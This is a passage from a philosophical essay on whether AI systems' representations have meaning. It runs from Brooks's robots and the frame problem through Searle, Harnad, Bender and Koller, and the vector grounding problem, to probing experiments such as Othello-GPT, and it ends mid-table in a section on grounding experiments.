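Brooks later wrote that his robot could handle the frame problem because it never consulted an internal description that might go out of date. This answers one part of the problem. A STRIPS program may still list a package as being at the depot after the truck carrying it has left, whereas a robot that looks in the truck will find the package. But looking reveals only what is there now, and R1 needed to predict what would happen if it pulled the wagon.

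Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance, but he concluded that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They respond only to a small, fixed set of features that their sensors can detect, so they never have to work out which features matter. They also don't learn. Dreyfus said that Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and Dennett hoped would eventually speak and handle objects, achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, the kind of claim that Dreyfus's brother had compared to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Dennett acknowledged that progress had been slower than expected and said that the project had run short of graduate students.

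Brooks thought that critics demanded too much. He called the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case anyone can think of "puzzlitis", and argued that handling such cases makes a robot more complicated and less reliable. Elephants can't play chess, but nobody concludes from this that they lack intelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who worries about sea monsters in McCarthy's river puzzle, but a weaker one to Dennett, because it is ordinary for one object to move when another carries it.

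Wheeler gives a more favorable account by dividing the problem in two. The *intra-context* problem is how a machine acts appropriately within one kind of situation, and the *inter-context* problem is how it adapts when that situation may change into any of an indefinite number of others. He thinks machines like Brooks's can deal with the first. His main example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by his song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, and she turns that way. The nerve cells between her ears and legs respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds don't steer her and she doesn't have to decide which sounds are relevant.

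Wheeler concedes that no collection of such special-purpose mechanisms could explain how an agent copes with open-ended new situations. Squirt, one of Brooks's smallest robots, illustrates the limit. It hid in dark corners and, after a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, went toward the source of the noise. This was a change of context in a sense, but its designers had chosen both activities and the signal for switching between them. Wheeler and Dreyfus thus agree that Brooks's robots avoid the inter-context problem. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to hide or collect cans, but it gives little support to the idea that more layers of the same kind would add up to human intelligence.

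Dreyfus and Wheeler disagree about what is missing. Dreyfus holds that any system that relies on representations will have to work out which of them are relevant, so the frame problem will return. Wheeler replies with a robot by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues that steers toward a light while avoiding obstacles. The robot makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid and uses it for its next movement. The map is a representation, but the robot doesn't have to judge whether it is relevant, because it is used only for steering. Wheeler's reply seems right, and it suggests that the trouble comes from large stores of general-purpose facts rather than from representations as such.

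To explain how an agent switches between contexts, Wheeler looks to systems whose parts continually change one another's roles. He cites GasNets, simulated neural networks in which a virtual gas spreads from some units and alters how others respond. Researchers had evolved them only for simple tasks such as homing, and Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". Dreyfus prefers the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognize smells. When a rabbit sniffs something familiar, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman found that the pattern reflects what the smell has come to mean to the rabbit, such as something to eat, and that learning a new smell slightly changes the patterns for all the others. The rabbit therefore doesn't retrieve a stored fact about the smell and then check whether it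 applies.

Recognizing a smell, as a rabbit does, is far simpler than realizing, as a person would, that the bomb is on the wagon. Dreyfus accepted this, and added that a machine would find the same things significant as we do only if it had a body, needs and a culture very like ours, which he thought engineers had no chance of modeling. But both proposals include something that Brooks had postponed, because they let experience or selection, rather than a designer, shape what the system responds to.

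## Whether learned representations have meaning of their own

A trained network learns its vectors, whereas Winograd wrote expressions such as (SUPPORT B1 B2) by hand. Searle thought this made no difference to whether a machine understands. In a 1990 article in *Scientific American*, he replaced the room in his thought experiment with a *Chinese gym*, a hall full of men who speak only English. Each man does the job of one unit in a neural network and passes messages to other men as units pass signals along their links. With the right adjustments, the hall gives correct answers to Chinese questions. None of the men understands Chinese, and Searle thought that the hall as a whole had no way to learn what any Chinese word meant.

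Paul and Patricia Churchland defended networks in the same magazine. They also doubted that classical programs would ever think, but their reason was that brains turn vectors into other vectors, with many units working at once, rather than applying rules to symbols. They thought a machine built on the same plan might think, though only research could settle whether it did. They replied to the gym argument that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so it doesn't matter that no man in the hall understands Chinese. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, so they calculated that a hall with one person per connection would need 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought that a crowd of that size, properly organized, might be a slow and peculiar brain.

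The gym is a weaker example than the room. In the room, Searle runs the whole program and can report that he understands no Chinese, but nobody in the gym runs the whole network. Searle therefore has to infer that the network understands no Chinese from the fact that no person in it does, and this inference from parts to whole was already the weakest step in his reply to the systems reply.

Searle's better argument was that one person working step by step can compute anything that a parallel network computes. This applies directly to today's language models, which run on digital chips and mostly multiply and add. A model with 10¹¹ weights needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a man doing one operation a second would take about 6,300 years to produce a single token. He could do it in principle, and he would learn no Chinese. But this is the same argument as the original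 Chinese room, so the same objections apply.

### Harnad on networks and language models

In 1990 Harnad remarked that neural networks escape the symbol grounding problem if they are not symbol systems. This is true but doesn't help much, since a vector that stands for horses needs a connection to horses as much as a symbol does. He also doubted that a simulated network would escape Searle's argument, since Searle could carry out the simulation by hand. If the simulation answers questions as well as a network of real parallel units, anyone who thinks only the real network understands must explain what the parallel units add.

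Harnad's doubt shows that the simulation is a symbol system for arithmetic, but its digits stand for numbers, not horses. If anything in a language model is about horses, it is a pattern among thousands of those numbers, and nobody wrote a rule for that pattern.

Language models are the closest thing yet to a test of Harnad's Chinese dictionary argument. He claimed that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary, even with all of Chinese literature to help. Developers have since trained networks that began with no language on far more text than that, and the networks became fluent. This counts against Harnad's suspicion that a machine would need a robot's abilities even to converse as people do, but it doesn't refute his claim about meaning, because he never held that fluent output would prove that a machine's words meant anything to it.

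In 2024 Harnad wrote that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, but that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. He suspected that language itself helps when there is enough of it, because definitions connect words to other words that readers have already grounded, and the form of sentences partly mirrors what they describe. Such a model has many verbal definitions, such as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes", but it has no detectors for horses or stripes, which in Harnad's view only the people who read and write the words have.

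### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against meaning in language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. If the other castaway reports a wild horse on her beach, the octopus replies "What color is it?" because similar replies have followed similar messages. It has never encountered a horse, and it cannot learn from the signals that the word stands for an animal.

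Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a network trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They expected the octopus in their thought experiment to be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it knew nothing about coconuts and could not give a useful answer.

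That expectation is now outdated. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and it therefore retells the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The argument then no longer depends on a failure in conversation, and it resembles the point about the kettle program, whose lines could equally be about even numbers. If the signals alone don't determine what they are about, learning more about their patterns won't settle it.

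But the castaway sent the word "horse" because there was a horse on the beach, so the signal is connected to the horse through the castaway. The later theories disagree mainly about whether such a connection can make the octopus's own states about anything.

### Five kinds of grounding

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply Harnad's question to neural networks and call it the *vector grounding problem*. They ask how vectors that a machine handles only by arithmetic could refer to things in the world without relying on someone's interpretation. They think part of the confusion arises because researchers use "grounding" for five different connections.

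| Kind of grounding | What it connects "horse" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Horses |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights and sounds of horses, and the movements of riding |
| Relational | Other words, such as "mare", "saddle" and "animal" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding, as when two people settle that "the horse" is the gray one |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database entry on what horses eat |

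Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another. A stored image of a horse needs something that makes it an image *of* horses. Two speakers can agree on which horse they mean only if their thoughts are already about horses, and a database entry for "horse" needs a meaning as much as the word "horse" does.

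This is a little unfair to Harnad, whose horse detector was supposed to take its input from real horses. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière also count direct contact between sensors and the world as a form of sensorimotor grounding, and deny that reference requires it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with an imaginary implant called a *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Developers use millions of these recordings to train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "horse" with the look of a mane and the feel of the reins, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But it would never have encountered a horse itself and, like a language model, would have only data from people's interactions with the world. The recordings would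 carry far more information about horses than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

### How a state could come to be about horses

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state means by what it is for.

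Suppose that training has produced a state, H, that becomes active when a text concerns horses. The argument then has four steps:

1. Horses affect people, who see them, ride them and write about them. What people write depends partly on what horses are like.
2. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit this text, so H carries information about horses through a long chain of causes.
3. Further training favors accurate answers about horses. If H helps to produce them, the training preserves H because of the information it carries.
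4. H now has a job, and it can fail at it. When it contributes to a false answer about horses, it misrepresents them.

The second step isn't enough by itself, because smoke carries information about fire without meaning anything. The chain's length is less of a problem, since most people can think about enriched uranium despite knowing of it only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. They admit that, unlike people, the model is connected to the world *only* through such chains.

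The third step relies on feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it answer the same question several times, and people rank the answers for qualities that include truthfulness. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

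1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. If "horses eat grass" scores 2 and "horses eat rabbits" scores 0, the probability that a person prefers the first is about 0.88. Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Training a network on people's rankings of its answers for truth changes what counts as a mistake. For a network trained only to predict text, "eggs" may be exactly the right prediction after "the horse laid three golden" in a fairy tale. After training on the rankings, a claim that horses lay eggs is wrong because of what horses are like.

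Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term *redescription fallacy* for the objection that a model is still only predicting tokens. The objection leaves out later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favored whatever helped animals reproduce, but it would be odd to infer from this that eyes don't see.

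### What the feedback rewards

The people ranking the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Many people believe that horses sleep standing up. Horses do doze that way, but they have to lie down for part of their sleep. If the rankers thought that horses never lie down, training would favor the wrong answer and whatever internal states produced it. H's function might therefore be to track what the rankers believe about horses.

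Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that grounding doesn't require accuracy, only a function that depends on how the world is. This works well enough where belief and fact agree, since people believe that horses eat grass because horses do. Where they differ, selection favored what people believed. Harnad's mushroom eaters had a similar difficulty with a toadstool that took thirty years to make anyone ill. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs correctly. This removes the opinions of the people doing the ranking, but it doesn't help ground what a model represents about horses.

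H may be about something for which people have no word. In a Brains Blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien" because training is so unlike a human life. H might track horses together with some feature of how people discuss them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to check, because almost any apparent mistake about horses could then be a correct statement about something else.

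They claim less for training on text alone, which they think can sometimes ground a state in a limited domain, as when a network that has learned to predict moves in a board game keeps track of the board position. In the first version of their paper, they also suggested that a prompt could set a temporary standard. If a user writes "spider 8, ant 6, horse" and the model adds a number, that number is right or wrong as a count of a horse's legs, but the standard lasts only as long as the conversation.

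On this theory, a camera or a body doesn't automatically help give a model's words meaning. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps a robot could perform, but nobody adjusted the model according to whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot added nothing to the meaning of the model's words. They are more favorable to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train a single network on images, language and movement together. If such a robot learned to lead a horse to its stable, training would keep some of its states because they helped get the horse there. That would be closer to what Harnad wanted than anything a text-trained model does, though Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think reference requires it.

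### Grounding borrowed from human authors

In an earlier review, Luciano Floridi and Taddeo rejected all eight proposed solutions to the grounding problem. Floridi thinks that language models get around the problem without solving it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) compares two routes from a question to an answer.

Suppose a girl at a riding school wants to know how to mount a horse. By the human route, she consults reliable books and draws conclusions from them. By the model's route, she types a prompt, the model produces tokens, and she interprets them. Let *h* be her situation, P_human(*h*) the set of propositions that an ideally careful reader could draw from the books, and P_AI(*h*) the set that she draws from the model's output. The output is *sound* if

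P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that everything in the output has support in the books. Any proposition without such support is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If the books all make the same mistake, a model that repeats it is still sound.

A gymnast, for whom a horse is a piece of equipment, might type the same prompt as a rider. To be safe for both, the output may contain only propositions in both of their sets. This rules out "Put your left foot in the stirrup", which is no use to the gymnast, and "Put both hands on the pommels", which is no use to the rider, but allows "Have an instructor with you". Floridi and colleagues define the safe answers to any prompt as the overlap of what is true to the sources in each situation that could have produced it.

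In Floridi and colleagues' scheme, people have a direct connection to the world through experience that the model lacks. The model's apparent competence about horses, for example, comes from writers who had seen horses, handled them and corrected one another about them. Floridi and colleagues treat hallucinations as intrinsic to this arrangement, not as faults that engineers will eventually remove.

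A model that has only text does depend on people to observe the world, and this dependence is important. If a new disease changed how horses behaved, their owners would notice, but the model couldn't detect the change until somebody wrote about it. The formal scheme, however, assumes from the start that the user interprets the output. It therefore describes borrowed meaning without showing that the model's states have no meaning of their own.

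Coelho Mollo and Millière accept nearly the same account as Floridi and colleagues of where a model's connection to horses comes from. But they distinguish how a state acquired its meaning from whether it has any now, since people who know about uranium only from others don't need an interpreter to give their thoughts meaning. They also see errors differently, since a state can misrepresent horses only if it represents them. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the reader supplies the standard by which the output is wrong. That seems right for a model that hasn't been trained for truthfulness. After such training, the standard has also shaped the model's states, so it is harder to say that it exists only in the reader.

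### Relations among words

In *inferential role semantics*, a more developed version of Winograd's view of meaning, a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. From "Dobbin is a horse" we can infer that Dobbin is an animal, has no horns and was once a foal. Training on text could give a model very many such connections, so on this view its word "horse" could have a full meaning even if the model has had no contact with horses.

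The view works best for words like "and". Anyone who infers "it is hot and full" from "it is hot" and "it is full", and infers each of these from "it is hot and full", fully grasps the meaning of "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's representations of such words might be as meaningful as they could be, but leave open whether this counts as reference.

They reject the view for ordinary nouns, because indefinitely many networks of representations are internally consistent, and something has to connect one of them with our world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid exactly like water illustrates the problem. Suppose the planet also has animals that look and behave exactly like horses but evolved separately. Its inhabitants might write exactly the same books as we do. A model trained on their books would have the same relations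 among its words as one trained on ours, yet their word "horse" refers to their animals. We can explain this difference by what caused the books, but not by the relations alone.

### Matching text to images

Someone who thinks that meaning depends mostly on relations can accept that point and reply that, on our own planet, enough relations exist to narrow the possible meanings a great deal. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images and sound arrange their vectors in similar ways.

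A small invented example shows how this could connect words with pictures. A text model gives these similarities between words:

```
horse–mule 0.8     horse–zebra 0.6     mule–zebra 0.4
```

An image model has sorted photographs into three unlabeled groups, with these similarities:

```
B–C 0.9            A–C 0.7             A–B 0.5
```

The two sets of numbers rank in the same order if C is the horses, B the mules and A the zebras. None of the other five ways of pairing words with groups fits as well. With ten words there are 3,628,800 pairings. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a computer checked every pairing for ten categories and matched images to words with up to 100% accuracy. A faster method for larger problems correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a standard collection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

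Ramidi and Scharp adopt the philosopher Anders Søgaard's explanation of such matches, which is that people tend to use words together when the things those words refer to occur together. "Horse" appears near "saddle" and "hay" because horses are often found near saddles and hay. Photographs show the same patterns for the same reason. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, a representation is about a thing if that thing helped produce these patterns in the right way, so "horse" in a language model's output is about horses.

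Ramidi and Scharp use this to answer the octopus argument. If the octopus had a camera, it could arrange its pictures by similarity, find the mapping that best fits the telegraph signals, and work out what the signals stand for. It could even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. But Bender and Koller's octopus had no camera, and Ramidi and Scharp also assume that theirs knows what its pictures are of. The example shows that text contains enough structure for a creature with some grounded representations to interpret it, which is much more than the original argument suggested. It doesn't show that the text was grounded for the octopus before it got the camera.

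Ramidi and Scharp rely on causes to explain the rest of the connection between words and things, and they admit that they only sketch how this works. Not every pattern in words comes from a matching pattern in things. "Dark horse" often appears near "election" because people use it for unexpected candidates. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbors in English and Portuguese, although there are no dragons. Ramidi and Scharp use such cases against the stronger claim that the shared structure reflects the fundamental nature of reality, and they allow that some words in the system aren't about anything. But they still need to explain which patterns connect a word with its object. They also lack an account of error as clear as the one that Coelho Mollo and Millière get from selection, since accurate and misleading patterns both have causes.

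Ramidi and Scharp also consider a less interesting explanation for the matches. Many training methods use similar mathematics, which might impose a common structure on different kinds of data, as a ZIP archive gives every file the same format.

### Inherited reference and referential profiles

Some philosophers think a word's history connects it to what it refers to. In Saul Kripke's theory of names, a speaker can refer to Napoleon without having met him because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had met him. Rhee reports that Mandelkern and Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024, arguing that the words in their training text have natural histories of use. Koch argued in 2025 that models' outputs can inherit reference from that text. On this view, when a model writes "horse", it continues a use of the word that began with people who dealt with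 horses.

A word's chain of use explains the meaning of the word in a model's output better than it explains the meaning of the model's internal states. A program that cut words out of newspapers and shuffled them would also produce "horse", with the same history of use, and nobody would say that any state of that program was about horses. Rhee, a physicist, thinks that something inside the model must carry the chain of use.

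Rhee suggests that reference involves an organized set of abilities and associations, called a *referential profile*, rather than one link between a word and an object. A speaker shows that she is talking about horses by how she tells them from mules, accepts corrections, answers questions and keeps to the topic. Someone who grew up on a farm and someone who has only seen racing on television may have very different profiles for "horse", but the profiles overlap enough for the two to talk about the same animals.

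A language model has no memories of horses, but it is trained on text in which millions of people made these distinctions and corrections. Rhee argues that training turns the patterns in that text into stable numerical structures. To continue a text, the model has to use the right profile for the context, which differs between "The horse refused the fence" and "She vaulted over the horse." Rhee concludes that a model may have a form of reference, but a derivative one that depends on human language throughout.

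Profiles describe people's use of "horse" better than a single link would. They also explain why so much text is necessary, since each distinction has to recur in many contexts before training makes it stable. But most of the evidence for a profile is behavioral, and Searle's opponents already had plenty of behavioral evidence. Rhee's claim about structures inside the model would separate a profile from a good imitation of one, and experiments on trained networks can test that claim.

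### Meaning without consciousness

None of these theories implies that a model is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's states can have content even if the system has no mind and doesn't understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that the two avoid saying whether models understand language, while holding that some models refer to things in the world. Their position is consistent, because much of what goes on in people's brains seems to be about things without being conscious, as when a rider's brain tracks her horse's gait while she thinks about lunch.

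Searle would not have accepted separating reference from consciousness. He came to hold that a state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. If he is right, H can't be intrinsically about horses unless the model could be conscious, whatever its history. Someone who disagrees can discuss reference first and leave consciousness for later.

A drawback of the separation is that meaning becomes fairly easy to attain. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the Brains Blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller so that it behaves successfully, and asked how that was different. On a teleosemantic theory, there may not be a difference in kind. A state inside a thermostat could be about the temperature of a room, in a very simple way. That sounds odd if "meaning" suggests somebody who means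 something, but less odd if the question is only whether a state has a subject matter and can misrepresent it. A positive answer to that question wouldn't give strong AI the understanding that Searle denied it.

### What people still supply

People still supply a great deal to a learned system, because they write the training text and developers decide what to include. The builders of Cyc might have stated by hand that horses are larger than dogs. Developers of a learned system don't have to, but the text contains that fact in many forms because its writers knew it.

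Developers also fix the list of tokens. Before training, the token for "horse" is only a number in this list, with a random vector, so the list gives it no more meaning than G3 had in the renamed kettle program. A language model can build an unfamiliar word from fragments, so its list restricts it much less than the kettle program's did. But Floridi and colleagues include the division into tokens among the points where a model can go wrong.

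The people who rank answers supply something closer to meaning, because they must understand an answer to judge it. Training on their rankings would certainly fail Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition, as a child's education would. It differs from hand design because the rankers never see H or decide what it stands for.

The comparison with hand-written programs raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière. The kettle program's author typed (HOT STOVE) because her stove was hot, so a causal chain runs from the stove to that line, much as one runs from horses to H. If she tested the program and kept the lines that led to true conclusions, she also selected them for the information they carried. HOT might therefore be about heat after all under the two conditions.

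They could reply that HOT had its function only because she understood it as a word for heat. Training gives H a function without anyone understanding H or even knowing that it exists, and this does answer Harnad's complaint that a symbol's connection to the world depends on an interpreter. But on this reply, how a representation was selected matters more than whether a person wrote it. If she had changed lines at random, without reading them, and kept whichever version stopped her kettle from boiling dry, she would still have typed every token. Yet there would be as much reason to think that those tokens have meaning as that H does.

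## Experiments on grounding inside trained networks

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires a trained network to have a state like H, which carries information about horses and helps produce answers about them. Researchers look for such states in two main ways. A *probe* tests whether a network's vectors contain information about some property of the world. An *intervention* changes the vectors and tests whether the network's behavior changes to match.

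### Probes and interventions

To build a probe for horses, a researcher runs many sentences through a network, records the vector that each one produces at a chosen layer, and labels each sentence as about a horse or not. She then fits a simple formula that predicts the labels from the vectors, and tests it on sentences she set aside. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. A *nonlinear* probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe may be computing the distinction that the researcher credits to the network.

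*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) collects other reasons for caution. Even a network with random weights passes on part of its input, so a probe can do better than chance on it. The wording of a sentence may reveal the answer. A network may also carry information that it never uses, as Dennett's robot R1 did. A probe of R1's memory would have found that the bomb was on the wagon, but R1 made its plan without using that fact.

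An intervention would have exposed the defect, because deleting the fact would have left R1's plan unchanged. Interventions are therefore stronger evidence that a network uses the information it carries. Because any large change to the vectors will disturb the output somehow, the researcher has to predict the particular change that should follow. For example, if she changes "horse" to "mule" inside the network, it should start to answer that the animal is usually sterile.

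To allow for revealing wording, Garg compares a probe's score with a *floor*, which is the score that simple features of the input achieve on their own, and a *ceiling*, which is the best score that the full input allows:

share of the gap covered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If simple features give 80% accuracy and 100% is possible, a probe with 90% accuracy closes half the gap between them.

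### A network trained on Othello moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment to use both methods. The experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color many times, and the legal moves depend on the current colors of all the discs.

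Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was represented by one of 60 tokens, such as A4, that named the square being filled. The network was not given the rules, the colors or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games does not explain this result, because when a network was trained without games that began with one particular opening move, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

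The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26% on a network with random weights.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the network's vector *x* until the probe reported a different state for that square:

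new *x* = old *x* − α × (∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *L* measures the difference between the board decoded by the probe and the board the researchers want, and α is a small step size. Networks are trained with the same procedure, except that here it changes the vector instead of the weights. The researchers repeated it at each later layer, because otherwise those layers used information about the original board and partly restored it.

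The network then predicted the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 cases, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions, scored against the altered board, averaged 2.68 errors. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers created boards that no legal game could produce, and the averages were 0.06 errors after the change and 2.59 for the original predictions. Nothing like these boards had occurred in training, so the network can't have been repeating moves from a similar game.

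Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg corrected this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showing that a linear probe works very well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move, instead of black or white. Changing the vectors along these directions also changes the network's moves, which removes most of the suspicion that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board.

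Garg's recheck supports the corrected version. A baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores later color changes labels about 80% of the squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network represents more than who placed each disc. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

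This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce more than a list of surface correlations. It also fits the selection theory of Coelho Mollo and Millière, since training presumably kept the board representation because it led to correct predictions. But the network encountered only tokens, and Harnad could reply that only the researchers connect its vectors with discs on a board. The vectors would work equally well if the 64 squares were sales territories that two companies captured from each other under the same rules. Searle's man could do all the arithmetic without realizing it had anything to do with a game.

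A causal theorist can answer the point about sales territories by saying that the training data came from Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) illustrates why the source matters by varying the rules, so that the same sequence of moves led to different boards. A list of moves therefore doesn't determine a board by itself, and a network has to learn which rules produced its data. This helps explain why the network's states fit one kind of game better than another, but it doesn't give the network any contact with a physical disc.

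### Colors, places and truth in language models

Ordinary text describes the world much less completely than a list of moves describes an Othello board. But in 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange color words much as people arrange colors by visual similarity. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced the result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and also obtained roughly the same arrangement without any text, from how often colors occur near one another in photographs.

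The color result supports the view that relations among words preserve relations among things. Harnad could accept this, because someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is between red and yellow and still be unable to pick out an orange cup. Huh and colleagues discuss a similar question from William Molyneux in 1688, whether a person who had known shapes only by touch would recognize them on first gaining sight. They think she would not, but would easily match the shapes she saw to those she had touched after some visual experience, and they cite evidence from blind children who gained sight. By this comparison, a language model has learned how colors relate to one another but still needs visual experience to recognize them.

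The results for geography are more mixed. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran place names through the Llama-2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion weights. They took the vector at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. Garg found that much of a place's position can be guessed from the spelling of its name, just as a reader can often guess which country Szczecin is in. A simple program using only short sequences of letters explained 61% of the variation in position for places around the world. The published probes explained between 63% and 77% of the remaining variation, so the models carry geographical information that the spelling doesn't supply.

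For places within New York City, the letters explained 33% of the variation, while the probes explained 22% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest. Those scores are not evidence of a map of the city. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a newer kind of probe that can follow curves. In the smallest Llama-2 model, it finds structure for places in the mainland United States and for the release dates of songs, books and films.

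A probe that correctly places towns it was not fitted on must be using an arrangement already present in the vectors. Harnad might object that the researchers supplied the coordinates, but they supplied them only as labels for fitting the probe. A better objection is that the model can't locate itself on this map or compare any part of it with the actual places. A probe alone also doesn't show that the model uses the map when answering a question about distance.

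Probes for truth bear on whether a network can misrepresent something. Some researchers have fitted them to statements such as "fifty-one is larger than forty-two". Garg found that in such collections the wording alone predicts truth with at least 97% accuracy, so a probe's success on them is little evidence that the network represents truth. But probes fitted on number comparisons were also 97% accurate on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly, where a program using the wording scored no better than chance. The models therefore seem to mark true statements in a similar way across very different subjects. They might instead be marking what people generally accept as true, a difficulty that also arose for training on people's rankings.

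### How a connection between words and scenes develops

The studies above examined networks after training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed the connection between words and scenes as it formed.

Wu and colleagues trained their networks mainly on transcripts of conversations with young children, from a collection called CHILDES. The transcribers had also noted what was happening, for example that a child ran to a toy box. Wu and colleagues gave every word two separate tokens, one for these scene notes and one for speech. The scene token for "book" and the spoken token for "book" started out unrelated, so a network could connect them only by learning from the data.

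In a typical test, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how well the network predicted the spoken token "book", and compared this with its prediction when the notes mentioned a toy instead. Their measure is the *grounding information gain*. For a noun *v* it is the average, over different contexts and different wrong nouns *u*, of

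log P(spoken *v* | scene *v*) − log P(spoken *v* | scene *u*)

If a network gives "book" a probability of 0.2 after the matching scene and 0.02 after the wrong one, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. A gain of zero means the scene made no difference. Wu and colleagues tested 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts and against the 99 others. They trained each network five times from different random starting points.

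In transformers, the gain rose during training. Wu and colleagues checked whether the networks had merely memorized which scene tokens and spoken tokens often occurred close together. Early in training, a count of these co-occurrences predicted fairly well which words showed a gain. Later it predicted this less well, even though the gain kept growing. This rules out simple memorization of co-occurrences as the explanation, though a more elaborate statistic might still account for the gain.

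The gain also appeared in Mamba-2, a more recent design, but hardly at all in one-directional LSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in order and carries everything forward in a state of fixed size. Wu and colleagues think it fails because it compresses the past and can't retrieve a particular item. Compression can't be the whole reason, since Mamba-2 also has a fixed-size state. The test also requires two abilities, matching a scene token to its spoken word and keeping that token available a few words later. An LSTM could fail because it lacks either one, so its failure is better evidence about memory than about meaning.

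To find where the connection was, the researchers measured how much each layer's prediction of the spoken word drew on the matching scene token. In a 12-layer transformer, this influence was concentrated in layers 7 to 9. The researchers also translated each layer's vectors directly into predictions, which improved markedly from layer 7.

Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Wu and colleagues called a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its influence on the prediction ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. They switched these heads off and, for comparison, switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. The table gives the average *surprisal* of the correct word, the usual measure of error in training. Higher numbers mean worse predictions.

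| Training steps | Aggregate heads | Nothing switched off | Other heads switched off | Aggregate heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
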